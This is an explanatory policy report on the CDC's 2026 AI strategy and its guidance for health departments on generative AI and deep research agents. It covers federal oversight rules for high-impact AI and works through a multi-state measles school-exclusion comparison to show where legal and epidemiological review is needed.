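# The CDC's 2026 AI Strategy and Its Encouragement of Agentic AI in Public Health

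## CDC, health departments and the tools called deep research

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the federal government's main public health agency and part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In March 2026 it published its first artificial intelligence (AI) strategy, along with two guides for the state, tribal, local and territorial health departments that do most of the country's public health work. The *AI Strategy* covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030. One objective under its four pillars is to evaluate, pilot and, "where appropriate", deploy agentic AI, meaning AI that makes and adjusts a plan and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human direction. The first guide, *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, deals mostly with chatbots. The second, *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health*, deals only with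 "deep research" tools, agents that search the web in many steps and write a report with citations.

The CDC almost certainly released the strategy on Thursday 12 March. *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses*, from the federal technology news outlet FedScoop, gives the day as Thursday. FedScoop's listing on 17 March showed that story as 14 hours old, which points to 12 March. *CDC Unveils AI Strategy to Improve Operations, Disease Detection & Response* (2026), from the trade site ExecutiveGov, gives the day as Friday and reports that the strategy came after the guide to agentic research. The guides may have gone up first and the strategy a day later. But FedScoop had interviewed CDC's acting chief AI officer for its story and described a simultaneous release, so Thursday is more likely.

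### Who does what in US public health

CDC began in 1946 as the Communicable Disease Center, to help states and localities control outbreaks, according to Sekar's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)* (2024). State and local governments still carry out most public health activities, and CDC gives them a large part of its budget as grants, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The Service counted 5,010 CDC grants worth more than $5.9 billion in fiscal year 2019, though that total includes research grants and money for nonprofits and foreign governments. CDC also lends staff to health departments and helps them investigate outbreaks.

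CDC also gathers data for health departments on a scale that no single state could. Its National Syndromic Surveillance Program collects patient data, with identifying details removed, from thousands of emergency departments. Software scans the data for unusual patterns, which state and local health departments can investigate, as John Breeden describes in Nextgov/FCW's *The CDC placed early bets on AI*.

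States hold most of the legal power over public health. CDC's page for health officials traces this power to the Tenth Amendment, which leaves states the "police powers" to regulate for health and safety. Tom Frieden, who headed CDC from 2009 to 2017, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does CDC Do* that the agency has no regulatory authority over states and localities, only "funding and moral authority".

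The two guides are advisory. CDC writes in the generative AI guide that its principles "are not requirements" for health departments. The advice may still be widely followed, since a county office with a handful of staff and no AI specialist is likely to rely on whatever CDC recommends. If a deep research report then turns out to be wrong, the county is accountable for how it used the report.

### Generative AI, agentic AI and deep research

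Generative AI produces text, images, audio or code in response to a prompt. A person types a request into a chatbot, gets back a draft, a summary or a translation, and decides what to do with it. The public inventory entry for CDC's staff chatbot, HHS's *ChatCDC*, states that staff must copy and paste the output, or type it in somewhere, for anyone to use it.

CDC took its definition of agentic AI from *Science & Tech Spotlight* (10 September 2025), a short explainer by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress. Under that definition, agentic AI builds on generative AI. Besides creating content, it can interact with its environment and "make and adjust plans" when the user has not clearly defined the actions needed to reach a goal. In GAO's customer service example, a generative system answers a question about the status of an order, while an agent works with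 the shop's other software to process a return. GAO divides the agent's work into sensing (collecting data), processing (deciding what to do) and acting.

GAO also concedes that there is no universally agreed definition of an AI agent. It lists properties that make a system more or less agentic, so the number of agents an agency reports depends on how agentic a system must be to count.

Deep research tools count as agentic because they choose their own steps. CDC describes them as agentic capabilities, offered by several commercial vendors, that can do research across the web, analyse the findings and write reports with citations. CDC tried the version made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Considerations for GenAI Adoption*, a 2026 slide deck by Rogers, the agency's acting deputy chief AI officer, lists a partnership with OpenAI to evaluate the tool.

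### One run, step by step

Suppose an epidemiologist at a state health department wants to know how other states keep unvaccinated children out of school during a measles outbreak. With OpenAI's deep research tool, she starts by describing the result she wants. She can also upload files or limit the search to websites she picks, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* as of late November 2026.

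The tool may then ask her a clarifying question, such as which states to cover or whether to include health department policies as well as statutes. Whether it does depends on the product. OpenAI's *Deep research*, the documentation for programmers who build on the same kind of model, warns that the model "simply starts researching based on the input it receives" unless the programmer adds a clarifying step. A health department that buys a tool another company built on OpenAI's interface would do well to find out whether it includes that step, because without it a vague request could start a long search.

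The model then plans its research by breaking the question into sub-questions. In this case, it might look for each state's statute, then its regulations, then any orders from recent outbreaks. In ChatGPT, the epidemiologist can read and edit the plan before the research begins.

The model then searches and reads, the stage where it differs most from an ordinary chatbot. It sends a query, looks over the results, opens a page, and chooses its next step based on what it found. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2 February 2025), reproduces one such sequence of steps. The task, taken from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), was to find the article among the 2012 conference proceedings in the journal *Scientific Reports* that does not mention plasmons or plasmonics (a topic in optics) and name the nano-compound it studied.

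The model started with a broad search for nanoparticle papers. When a web page did not load properly, it generated two possible explanations, that the site had blocked it or had misidentified it as outdated software, and proposed looking for a cached copy. Later it identified four candidate papers, some of them about plasmonics. It broadened the search with new terms, then narrowed it to other subjects such as graphene. The published part of the trail contains nearly twenty searches and page visits. OpenAI hid the ending to protect the benchmark's answer.

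The model learned that sequence through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. OpenAI trained it on hard browsing and reasoning problems, and it learned to backtrack when a line of search went nowhere. For the measles question, the model might find that one state handles exclusions through county orders and revise its plan to look for those. The epidemiologist can follow its progress and interrupt to change the focus or sources.

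At the end she gets a structured report with citations or source links, a list of the sources used and a history of how the research progressed. At launch, OpenAI said a run would take 5 to 30 minutes. That speed has an obvious appeal for CDC. Travis Hoppe, then the agency's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that staff commonly spend three to four hours on a "deep dive" into a subject.

CDC describes these reports as having "transparent reasoning", which is a bit generous. The activity history shows a user which pages the tool visited, but not whether it interpreted a statute correctly or missed an amendment on another page. Someone has to open the links and read the sources to check that.

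### Agents that read and agents that act

A deep research run stops at the report. That holds even when the user connects the tool to an office document store such as SharePoint, which OpenAI's version now allows: OpenAI states that deep research uses the "read actions" of connected apps and does not use their write actions. It can take in a file, but it does not edit the file or send it to anyone. (Reading alone can still cause trouble if the document store holds patient records. That is a privacy problem, and it arises before the tool has written a word.)

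Other agents make changes in the systems they work with. The customer service agent GAO describes processes a return in the shop's systems. A public health equivalent might take in a laboratory result, open a case record, fill in the fields and message the patient's doctor. The difference mainly affects when a human can catch a mistake. A reviewer can catch an error in a report before anyone relies on it, but an agent that acts may have altered the record and sent the message before anyone looks, unless its builders made it wait for approval. GAO warns that such mistakes could go undetected without sufficient oversight. It adds that many existing ways of evaluating AI do not suit agents because they ignore how an agent interacts with other systems.

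CDC's strategy covers both kinds. Its objective refers to "adaptive, goal-driven automation" and to strengthening research, data sharing and data integration, and the wording does not limit it to tools that write reports. The agentic research guide covers only report-writing tools. A health department that takes the strategy as encouragement to let an agent update its case records will find plenty of general advice on oversight in the two guides, but nothing on how to test or supervise that kind of agent. This gap is easy to miss because news coverage of the release tended to use "agentic" and "deep research" interchangeably.

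### How CDC got here

CDC used machine learning for jobs such as flu forecasting long before chatbots, and Hoppe called the new strategy more of a "formalization of the policy" than a fresh start. The agency published a vision for AI in 2023 as part of its Public Health Data Strategy, Nextgov/FCW reported. That November it began 15 generative AI pilots, according to *Moving AI Tools into Government* (Fawaz, 2024), a talk by a fellow in CDC's Office of Science. The pilots Fawaz showed in detail did modest text tasks. One sorted public comments on proposed rules into support, opposition and unclear, and got 77% of 435 comments right.

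The staff chatbot came out of this work. CDC built its own chatbot on OpenAI's models, using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service inside the agency's cloud, so that staff could experiment without sending material to outside websites. Pilots started in late 2023, and Fawaz's slides of 2 May 2024 list the chatbot as generally available. CDC says it was the first federal agency to offer a secure generative AI chatbot to all staff, and that the chatbot has more than 10,000 users. In its report on the 2026 release, FedScoop simplified this history by writing that, according to the agency, CDC gave ChatGPT to all its workers in 2023.

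CDC released its strategy later than planned. In a spring 2024 interview for FedScoop's *CDC’s generative AI pilots include school closure tracking, website updates*, Alan Sim, then CDC's chief data officer, said he hoped to release one by "late spring to early summer". A draft already existed, which Fawaz's slides show in four parts (adoption, trustworthy AI, data and technology, capacity-building). These closely match the four pillars CDC published almost two years later. The outline does not mention agents, and OpenAI's deep research tool did not exist yet.

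In September 2025 HHS gave ChatGPT to employees across the department, including those at CDC. CDC was also evaluating deep research that year. On 4 December 2025 HHS announced a department-wide AI strategy, aimed first at internal operations, and CDC's own strategy followed three months later. By then, according to Rogers, the agency had four AI tools for staff: ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and the in-house chatbot.

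Writing AI guidance for outsiders was a change for CDC. In 2024 the agency had internal guidance on generative AI, which had been through about 500 reviewers' comments. Sim shared it with other federal agencies, but CDC declined to give FedScoop a copy. Two years later, CDC published guidance on its website for every health department in the country.

Hoppe cited demand as the reason, telling FedScoop that guidance on the technology is "one of the number one asks" from CDC's partners and that the agency wanted to share where deep research had worked in its own trial and where it had fallen short. (He was already leaving his post; GovCIO Media's *CDC's AI Strategy Embraces Speed, Flexibility* introduces him as the "outgoing" acting chief AI officer.) He gave no figure for the requests, but Rogers's slides lend his account some support by crediting feedback from a work group of the Council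 of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) and from other outside partners.

CDC probably wrote the guides to spread the tools as well as to answer questions about them, since the strategy makes it an objective to publish resources that "support accelerated and sustained AI adoption" in health departments. Meghan Mead, a lawyer writing in Network for Public Health Law's *AI in Public Health Data Modernization* (2026), welcomes the guides but doubts that the benefit will spread evenly. She expects the departments that already have the most resources to be best equipped to use the guidance, and she points out that money for AI projects is scarcer than advice about them.

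## What the strategy commits CDC to

CDC's strategy fits on one web page and lists 17 objectives under four pillars. The pillars cover adoption (using AI to detect disease sooner and cut paperwork), governance and public trust, data platforms, and workforce training. Agentic AI appears in one objective, under adoption. Several other objectives concern health departments. CDC plans to publish resources for them, help with training, and give them access to AI tools through its own data platforms.

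### The agentic objective, clause by clause

The objective's condition, "where appropriate", attaches only to deployment. CDC has committed itself to assessing agents and trying them on a small scale, and has kept the right to stop there. If it evaluated two agents, piloted one and deployed none, it would have met the objective. (It is unlikely to stop there. Almost a tenth of CDC's roughly 100 AI uses in 2025 were agentic, FedScoop reported, so the sentence partly describes work already under way.)

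Most of the purposes CDC lists for these systems concern data and research, from making better use of public health data to speeding up access to it. CDC puts research and data integration in one clause without distinguishing them. A deep research tool would help with the research, but data integration is riskier because an agent that joins a hospital's laboratory result to a state's case report has to open both records, decide whether they belong to the same person and save the link.

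In the list, CDC also claims that agentic systems "surpass traditional models in flexibility and decision-making", but it cites no evidence for this. The strategy has only two footnotes, one listing federal AI directives and the other citing a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CDC also does not define "traditional models". The term could mean the statistical models behind flu forecasts, software that follows fixed rules, or ordinary chatbots, and an agent might outperform some of these but not others.

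The claim about flexibility is believable almost by definition, since an agent, unlike a fixed program, can revise its plan. To show that agents also improve decision-making, someone would have to compare the same decisions made with an agent and with a fixed program, and count the errors. CDC's own advice is also in some tension with the claim about decision-making. CDC recommends in its guide to agentic research that health departments avoid deep research when a task needs professional judgement, FedScoop reported.

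The grammar also allows a more charitable reading, in which "surpass" is a condition and CDC will pursue only agents that outperform the older method. That would be a sensible rule, but CDC would still have to say which method it means and how it would measure performance.

### What is missing, and what is new

CDC gives no budget for any objective and no deadline earlier than the end of fiscal year 2030. It says it will keep refining "clear performance metrics" but publishes none. It names no official responsible for any objective and does not explain how staff would decide whether deploying an agent is "appropriate".

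CDC probably has internal criteria for evaluating technologies. Hoppe told FedScoop that when a technology falls short, the agency asks what would have to change for it to "meet the criteria". The strategy does not include those criteria, so health departments cannot borrow them from it.

The strategy also contains no rules specifically for agents. It does not state which records an agent may change, when it must wait for a person's approval, how long to keep a log of its actions, or who may switch it off.

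Some of these omissions are normal, because CDC cannot promise money that Congress has not appropriated, and detailed technical rules for agents written in early 2026 would probably be outdated by 2030. The lack of measurable targets is harder to excuse, because CDC sets them elsewhere. CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy Milestones for 2026*, the yearly update to its plan for modernising public health data, sets a target of at least 42 of 59 health departments feeding electronic case reports into their live surveillance systems. CDC could have set a similar target for agents, such as comparing three of them with the existing method and publishing the results by a given year.

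The strategy mixes new commitments with duties CDC already had. Most of the AI-specific duties come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), issued in April 2025, gave large agencies 180 days to write an AI strategy. That requirement applied to HHS as a department and did not require a separate strategy from CDC, so the CDC strategy is voluntary, as are its agentic objective and most of its plans for health departments.

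Much of the governance pillar restates existing duties. CDC commits to following federal security and privacy law, as it was already required to do. It also commits to reviewing its policies "as needed" for alignment with federal directives, although OMB had given agencies 270 days, until late December 2025, to do that for M-25-21. The objective on outside vendors' AI is partly new. OMB already required testing and certain contract terms, but a consistent set of CDC controls, scaled to the risk, would add to those requirements.

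Rogers's slides list one governance objective as developing the means to "validate and manage risks from AI use". The published page instead commits CDC to obeying existing law. The slides are undated and Rogers may have been paraphrasing, but validation would have been a more useful commitment than obeying existing law.

### What existing rules require of an agent with health records

Suppose CDC wanted an agent that reads incoming laboratory results, matches each to a case record, and messages the health department when something is missing.

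AI built into CDC's own systems would first have to satisfy the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which requires agencies to secure their information systems. CDC writes that it will treat such AI as falling under that law. In practice, an official has to sign an "authorization to operate", a formal decision that the security risk is acceptable. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memo M-25-22, makes that signature a condition of deployment. According to HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), HHS relies on a NIST catalogue of security and privacy controls for these decisions and is trying to speed up the process for AI products.

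For the laboratory agent, the official would want to know which records its account can read, which it can change, and whether every action is logged. The signature covers security and privacy controls, but it does not guarantee that the agent matches results to the right patients. OMB treats accepting the risk of an AI use as a separate decision.

The Privacy Act applies when a federal agency keeps records about people and looks them up by name or another identifier, as this agent probably would. CDC would have to publish a notice describing the records and their uses. It could disclose the records outside the agency only with the person's consent or under one of the Act's exceptions. A message from the agent would count as a disclosure, just as an employee's email would. When agencies use such records to make decisions about someone, they must also keep them accurate enough to be fair,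 so a wrong match could be a legal problem as well as a medical one. The E-Government Act also requires a privacy impact assessment, which explains what personal information a system collects and how the agency protects it.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds only health care providers, insurers, data clearinghouses and the contractors that handle patient data for them. A hospital may send records to a public health agency without the patient's permission, and HIPAA generally stops applying to those records once they reach an agency outside these groups, so CDC writes that it will comply "where applicable". Where the law does apply, staff would have to limit the agent to the information it needs for the task, keep records of access, and sign a contract requiring the vendor to protect the data. A county health department that runs a clinic could well come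 under HIPAA even when CDC does not.

M-25-22 governs the purchase. It covers contracts that agencies put out for bids from the end of September 2025, and later renewals. The vendor may keep agency data only when that is reasonably necessary for the contract. The contract must permanently bar the vendor from training its commercial models on nonpublic inputs or outputs, unless the agency explicitly agrees. When CDC runs its own evaluation, OMB requires it to use test data it has defined, which the vendor should not be able to see. For the laboratory agent, the test data might be a few thousand old results whose correct matches staff already know.

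One provision looks weak for agents because OMB asks agencies only to "consider" requiring notice before a vendor adds new features. A software update could let a tool edit files that it could only read when CDC tested it.

Neither OMB memo binds health departments. The Privacy Act does not cover a state's own records, and FISMA applies to a state system only in special cases, such as when the state runs it on a federal agency's behalf. A department that deployed the same agent would mainly have to follow state law, HIPAA where it applies, and the terms of its grants.

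### When OMB counts AI as high-impact

M-25-21 sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI. OMB considers a use of AI high-impact when the output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights and privacy, access to government services, human health and safety, and critical infrastructure. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so CDC could not avoid the label just by having an employee give final approval.

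(OMB is not entirely consistent about this. In M-25-22, OMB gives the test as "the primary basis", which is narrower. A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis.)

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. An agency that thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer. The list does not include disease surveillance, but it does include "food safety mechanisms," which might cover some work on foodborne outbreaks. CDC would have to apply the general definition to most surveillance tools, and OMB does not require a written justification if CDC decides that a tool falls outside that definition.

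### A literature search and an outbreak queue

A literature agent might search public journals for studies of how *Legionella* bacteria survive in cooling towers, without using any health records. An epidemiologist would then read its report, open the studies and interpret them. CDC would still need a security authorization for the tool, but the output is background reading and probably not high-impact. If the search is part of a research project, M-25-21 may not apply, because OMB exempts the use of AI to carry out basic or applied research.

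The answer could change even if the software stayed the same. If a manager started copying the agent's recommended chlorine levels straight into advice for hotels, the agent's output would become a principal basis for actions that affect people's health.

Suppose an outbreak agent decides which reports get investigated. Health departments send in 200 clusters of illness a week, and the agent ranks them and opens investigations into the top 20. If it ranks a real outbreak 21st, people may fall ill as a result, so on any ordinary reading the agent is high-impact. OMB's account of AI risk covers systems that perform a background task or silently decline to act, and this agent would decline to act on 180 of the 200 clusters.

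CDC would then have to put seven safeguards in place. OMB wrote them in general terms, and for the outbreak agent they might work like this:

1. **Testing before deployment.** Staff run the agent on last year's reports and count the real outbreaks it would have passed over. If the vendor will not open up its model, they can test it by sending it queries and examining the outputs.
2. **An impact assessment.** Staff write down the agent's purpose, data, costs, possible harms and expected benefit over the present process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop it reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
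3. **Continued monitoring.** Staff keep checking the rankings, since both the diseases and the way departments report them will change.
4. **Training.** The people who act on the rankings learn how this particular system works and where it tends to fail.
5. **Human oversight.** An epidemiologist might review a random sample of low-ranked clusters each week. Where practicable there must also be a fail-safe, such as going back to ranking by hand.
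6. **Appeals.** People whom a decision harms get a timely human review "when appropriate". This one fits badly, because a family that falls ill in an uninvestigated outbreak will not know that a ranking existed. The health department that sent in the report is more likely to object.
7. **Feedback.** Users and the public get a way to comment, where appropriate.

OMB exempts a pilot from the seven safeguards if it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out where possible. Staff must still apply the safeguards "where practicable". OMB sets no maximum length or size, so an outbreak agent could steer real investigations for months under the pilot rules. The exemption matters for CDC's strategy because evaluating and piloting are the parts CDC has firmly committed to.

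The chief AI officer can also waive one or more safeguards for a particular system, after finding in writing that a safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground would be easy to argue in a fast-moving epidemic. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and may not delegate the power, so the decision for CDC would seem to rest with HHS's chief AI officer rather than CDC's own. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, OMB told agencies to post a public summary of each waiver, with its justification, by 3 April 2026.

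An agency has less need of a waiver if it never classifies a system as high-impact, and HHS has set an uncomfortable precedent. In 2024, its refugee resettlement office listed a planned AI tool that would read reports about the safety of children who had left the office's care and recommend which reports staff should handle first. HHS labelled the tool safety-impacting under the rules at the time. A very similar entry for 2025 doesn't mention setting priorities, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* HHS presumed that use was high-impact, then decided it was not, reasoning that the tool only extracts data and checks that forms are complete.

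Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be using the "principal basis" wording as a workaround. HHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions, and its published reasons are too brief for an outsider to judge who is right. CDC could similarly describe the outbreak agent as software that only organises reports for staff to review.

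M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact uses or stop those uses. HHS had written that any division unable to meet the deadline would stop using the tool until it complied. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that when the deadline passed, HHS was among the departments that had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered a request for comment. That is poor public accounting, but only weak evidence that CDC failed to comply. The two uses that HHS had marked high-impact belonged to other divisions, and neither was yet in full use, so CDC may have had nothing to fix.

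### The HHS strategy it sits under

HHS dated its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* 30 September 2025, within OMB's deadline, but did not release it until December. The plan has five pillars: governance, shared infrastructure, workforce, research, and the delivery of care and public health. Its tone is bolder than that of CDC's strategy. The deputy secretary writes that HHS is "all in", and the department wants a "try-first" culture among staff.

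Agentic AI does not appear in the plan from HHS, CDC's parent department. CDC's strategy devotes a separate objective to agents, though it uses more cautious verbs than the HHS plan. It also gives far more space to health departments. Hoppe told FedScoop that the HHS strategy set out higher-level priorities and that CDC wanted to focus on what was specific to public health.

HHS's strategy gives more detail on measurement than CDC's. It lists example metrics under each pillar, including the share of high-impact uses with completed assessments, the percentage of time saved in each role, and overdose deaths averted. It sets no baselines or targets for them, and attributing a fall in overdose deaths to a piece of software would be very difficult. But HHS could readily publish the share of uses with completed assessments, and CDC's strategy has no comparable metric.

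HHS also describes how it will review tools as they move from development to full use, and how it will modify or retire those that perform poorly. CDC does not discuss retiring AI tools, but as part of HHS it is subject to the department's review process, including an AI governance board that should meet at least twice a year. That process formally fills some of the gap, but an annual or twice-yearly review is a slow way to catch problems with an agent that makes changes every day, and the HHS plan has no controls written for agents either.

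### What has happened since March 2026

CDC released its 2026 data strategy milestones at the end of April, according to the Network for Public Health Law, and three of them turn parts of the AI strategy into targets for the year. One was to publish generative AI guidance and other resources for health departments. CDC had published its two guides the month before, so it had largely met this target before announcing it. The agency has since published a third resource, on how scientists should disclose their use of generative AI.

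The second target requires more of CDC. By the end of 2026, CDC aims to "establish and/or foster" at least one partnership with an AI provider that gives health departments access to AI technology. This would help with the shortage of money that Mead described. The terms are vague, however. CDC describes the milestone as health departments exploring AI tools "at no cost", but the target itself is to "explore provisioning" of tools at "minimal cost", so CDC could meet it without any county receiving a free licence. CDC also describes the partnership as a chance to do market research on advanced AI, which is useful to CDC but gives the vendor a way to reach future customers. CDC does not appear to have announced a partner.

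The third target is to use AI to compare at least three data sources on the One CDC Data Platform, CDC's shared system for public health data. This might mean checking whether a rise in emergency department visits matches a rise in positive laboratory tests. Either an agent or ordinary statistical software could do this. None of the three milestones mentions agents.

GovCIO Media reported that Hoppe was leaving but gave no reason and named no successor. The strategy doesn't assign any objective to a named official, so outsiders can't easily tell who is now responsible for the objective on agents.

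Fiscal year 2026, the first of the strategy's five, ended on 30 September. As of early December, CDC seems to have published no progress report or revision and announced no new agent deployments. The closest thing to progress was at its parent department, HHS, which in June was planning a pilot of more sophisticated AI tools to learn how employees use them and what deploying them across the department would require (Kelley, 2026, *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*).

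## What CDC tells health departments about deep research

CDC wrote its guide to deep research tools for "early-stage research and planning". The short web page lists conditions for and against using the tools, advice on prompts, six sample prompts and five principles. CDC names five kinds of work that suit the tools: literature synthesis, scans of policy and law across jurisdictions, strategic planning, drafting public messages, and comparing programmes or regulations. It took that list from its 2025 trial. CDC's *Collaborating with Partners* describes an assessment of health departments' needs and their awareness of, use of and worries about AI, which the agency carried out with the CDC Foundation, a nonprofit that supports its work.

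Like its companion, the guide is advisory, but its wording on expert review is slightly inconsistent. In the conditions and principles, CDC states that a qualified person should check the output before use, while in the prompting advice it suggests only that departments "consider" such a review. Since CDC also calls human oversight "essential", the softer word is probably just politeness, as CDC cannot give health departments orders.

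### A measles question

The measles question could instead come from a county health department that wants to compare the school exclusion rules of six other states (Arizona, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Texas and West Virginia). Its board of health wants the comparison before it advises its own state's legislature.

Many counties have reason to ask about measles. CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026) reports 6,943 confirmed cases for the year up to 3 December, the most since 1991. In November, the Pan American Health Organization determined that the country had lost its measles elimination status.

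### Where the tool fits

A county comparing policies across states is starting with a task that CDC gives as an example of a clearly defined scope. If the county does not specify details such as the states, the disease or the date, the model will fill them in, and a reviewer will not know whether a missing state was left out by mistake or on purpose.

CDC also favours tasks that require pulling together public information quickly. Deep research mostly saves reading time, and this question requires a lot of reading because a state may have a statute, a regulation under it and separate guidance for schools.

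The rules differ in ways that a yes-or-no table would not show. The Arizona Legislature's *Exemptions; nonattendance during outbreak* bars pupils without documentary proof of immunisation from attending during an outbreak period, which the state or local health department determines. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) allows the county health director to declare an emergency if there is a case in a school. An older version on the Florida Senate website also requires the school board to then temporarily exclude pupils who are not immunised. The West Virginia Office of Epidemiology and Prevention Services gives exposed pupils with no recorded dose 72 hours from exposure to get vaccinated or stay home, even if they hold a medical exemption.

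Texas and Iowa both use a 21-day measles exclusion period, but they start counting at different points. Texas schools must exclude exposed, unimmunised pupils for at least 21 days after each pupil's last exposure, according to the state health department's *School Guidance Measles* (Texas DSHS). Iowa's health department tells schools to exclude all exempt pupils in the school until 21 days after the last case (Iowa HHS, 2026). Suppose an unvaccinated child sits near a pupil with measles on 1 March and goes home that day, and another pupil comes to school with measles on 15 March. The child could return around 22 March in Texas but would stay home until about 5 April in Iowa.

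Finding and comparing these texts is a good use of the tool. They are also free to read online, so a reviewer can open any source the model opened. CDC counts this free access in the tool's favour.

Open sources can still be out of date. CDC recommends its own publications as a source, but its *Vaccination Laws* relies on a review of state school rules that the agency completed in 2019. Since 2025, at least nine states have made non-medical exemptions easier to get, according to KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026). News stories go out of date even faster. A tool that found only the 2025 coverage of Florida's plan to drop some school vaccine mandates might report that the mandates were gone, but the effort had stalled by the end of April, according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*.

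Texas DSHS has two conflicting versions of its school guidance online. Under one, exposed pupils with a single dose of vaccine may stay in school. Under the other, schools must send home every exposed pupil without two doses or proof of immunity. The two-dose version is probably older, since *Notes from the Field* reports that officials applied that standard in the West Texas outbreak of early 2025. A model that found only that version would probably misstate Texas's current guidance while citing a real state web page.

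This is why CDC wants an expert who can validate both the prompt and the output. Even a careful reader can't tell from the output alone that an exception is missing. For this comparison, the county needs a lawyer and an epidemiologist, but a county attorney knows one state's law and may never have read Idaho's. CDC does not discuss this problem, although the multi-state comparisons it recommends will nearly always raise it. The county could ask each state's health department to confirm its own row of the table.

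The last condition CDC lists as favourable for deep research is that the output is a first draft. An error that takes someone an afternoon to fix in a draft table could keep a child out of school for three weeks if it appeared in a letter to parents.

### Where CDC advises against it

The county can easily respect some of the seven conditions on CDC's other list. It should not give the tool personal data, such as the names and vaccination records of exposed pupils, because the department loses control of whatever it sends to an outside system, and comparing laws doesn't require such data. The county can also avoid vague prompts. "How do states handle measles in schools?" could mean vaccine mandates, exclusion, closures or case reporting, and CDC warns that prompts this broad raise the risk of incomplete results and hallucinations (content the model makes up).

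Gaps from restricted sources are harder to avoid, because the tool cannot read material behind a paywall or login and may answer from free summaries instead. For this question, the missing material could include court decisions and annotated codes in subscription legal databases, which the lawyer would have to search separately.

CDC also advises against using deep research when a comprehensive review is necessary. Such a review is needed to support a claim about all fifty states, but not for a first look at six. The Education Commission of the States' *State Information Request Vaccine Exemption Information* qualifies its count as "at least 32 states" and describes the work behind it as a preliminary scan.

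CDC recommends the tool for rapid synthesis but warns against it when the deadline leaves too little time to refine the prompt and check the result. The two pieces of advice are compatible because the tool speeds up the search but not the lawyer's reading. However, they rule out using it at the most urgent point in an outbreak, when a health department would most like help. According to CDC, a person with measles is contagious from four days before the rash. By the time a doctor recognises the rash, West Virginia's 72 hours may have run out for the classmates exposed earliest. The county should run its comparison in August, before any school has a case.

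The remaining two conditions are professional judgement and statistical precision, where the lawyer and the epidemiologist have to take over.

### The lawyer's part

CDC tells health departments not to use deep research for legal decisions "such as interpreting laws". It gives no reason, but such decisions need someone who can weigh conflicting provisions and be accountable for the result. Even a simple comparison can quickly turn into interpretation, as it did in Idaho.

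The Idaho Legislature's *Governance of schools* lets a school board exclude pupils who are "not immune and have been exposed" to an infectious disease. A model could quote that, link to it and enter "yes" in Idaho's row. But Idaho also has a medical freedom law, which legislators amended in 2025. The last subsection of the Idaho Legislature's *Medical mandates prohibited* says that, regardless of any other law, "under no circumstance may a healthy person be excluded in a disease outbreak" because of vaccination status.

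Informed readers disagree about the result. Varma (2025), a physician and epidemiologist, argues in *Idaho’s Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* that the law forbids a standard way of controlling outbreaks. Idaho EdNews' *A concern, but not a surprise* (2026) reports that the power to send unvaccinated pupils home "has survived". A Nampa School District administrator told the outlet that the district would decide case by case and might exclude unvaccinated pupils during "rampant spread".

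A lawyer would have to work out whether a child with a recent exposure and no symptoms counts as "healthy", and whether excluding a pupil for lack of immunity is the same as excluding them for vaccination status, since people can also become immune through infection. The lawyer would also have to work out which provision takes precedence. The "notwithstanding" wording favours Varma's reading, but the schools have a real argument too, because an earlier subsection of the same law makes its ban on school vaccine mandates subject to the board's exclusion power, which it cites by number.

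A tool could also pick up the wrong dispute. East Idaho News' *Lawsuit claims Idaho law bans daycares from sending home sick kids* covers a disagreement between the plaintiffs and the governor about children who are already ill. Resolving that disagreement would not settle how the law applies to a child without symptoms.

The county can leave Idaho's row marked "disputed," but an Idaho school district would need legal advice because the state attorney general or the county prosecutor can seek a court order under the medical freedom law.

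CDC recommends deep research for "policy and legal scans" but warns against using it to interpret laws. Even a one-word summary of a statute is an interpretation, so a table of legal provisions would be safer if it quoted each one exactly and left the "may schools exclude?" column blank for a lawyer to fill in.

### The epidemiologist's part

The board would learn from the comparison that other states use 21 days, but not whether 21 days is the right choice. CDC says the rash appears 7 to 21 days after exposure, usually 10 to 14, so the figure matches the top of CDC's range.

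A shorter quarantine might work nearly as well. *Informing quarantine policy for measles control in primary school and daycare settings* simulated primary schools in Flanders, Belgium. Cutting quarantine from 21 days to 18 raised the risk of another wave of infection by 16–37%, but later cases still came to at most 3.2% of the school.

A deep research tool could find that study and quote it correctly, but someone then has to decide whether it applies locally. First-dose vaccine coverage in Flanders was 96% in 2020, while Idaho EdNews reports that fewer than 42% of kindergartners in one Idaho county had received the measles vaccine. The simulation included settings with coverage as low as 20%, where vaccinating pupils after exposure could reduce the risk further. But for a local estimate, the epidemiologist would have to run a model with the county's own coverage and school sizes. CDC rules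 out deep research for calculations like this, which need statistical precision or reproducible results.

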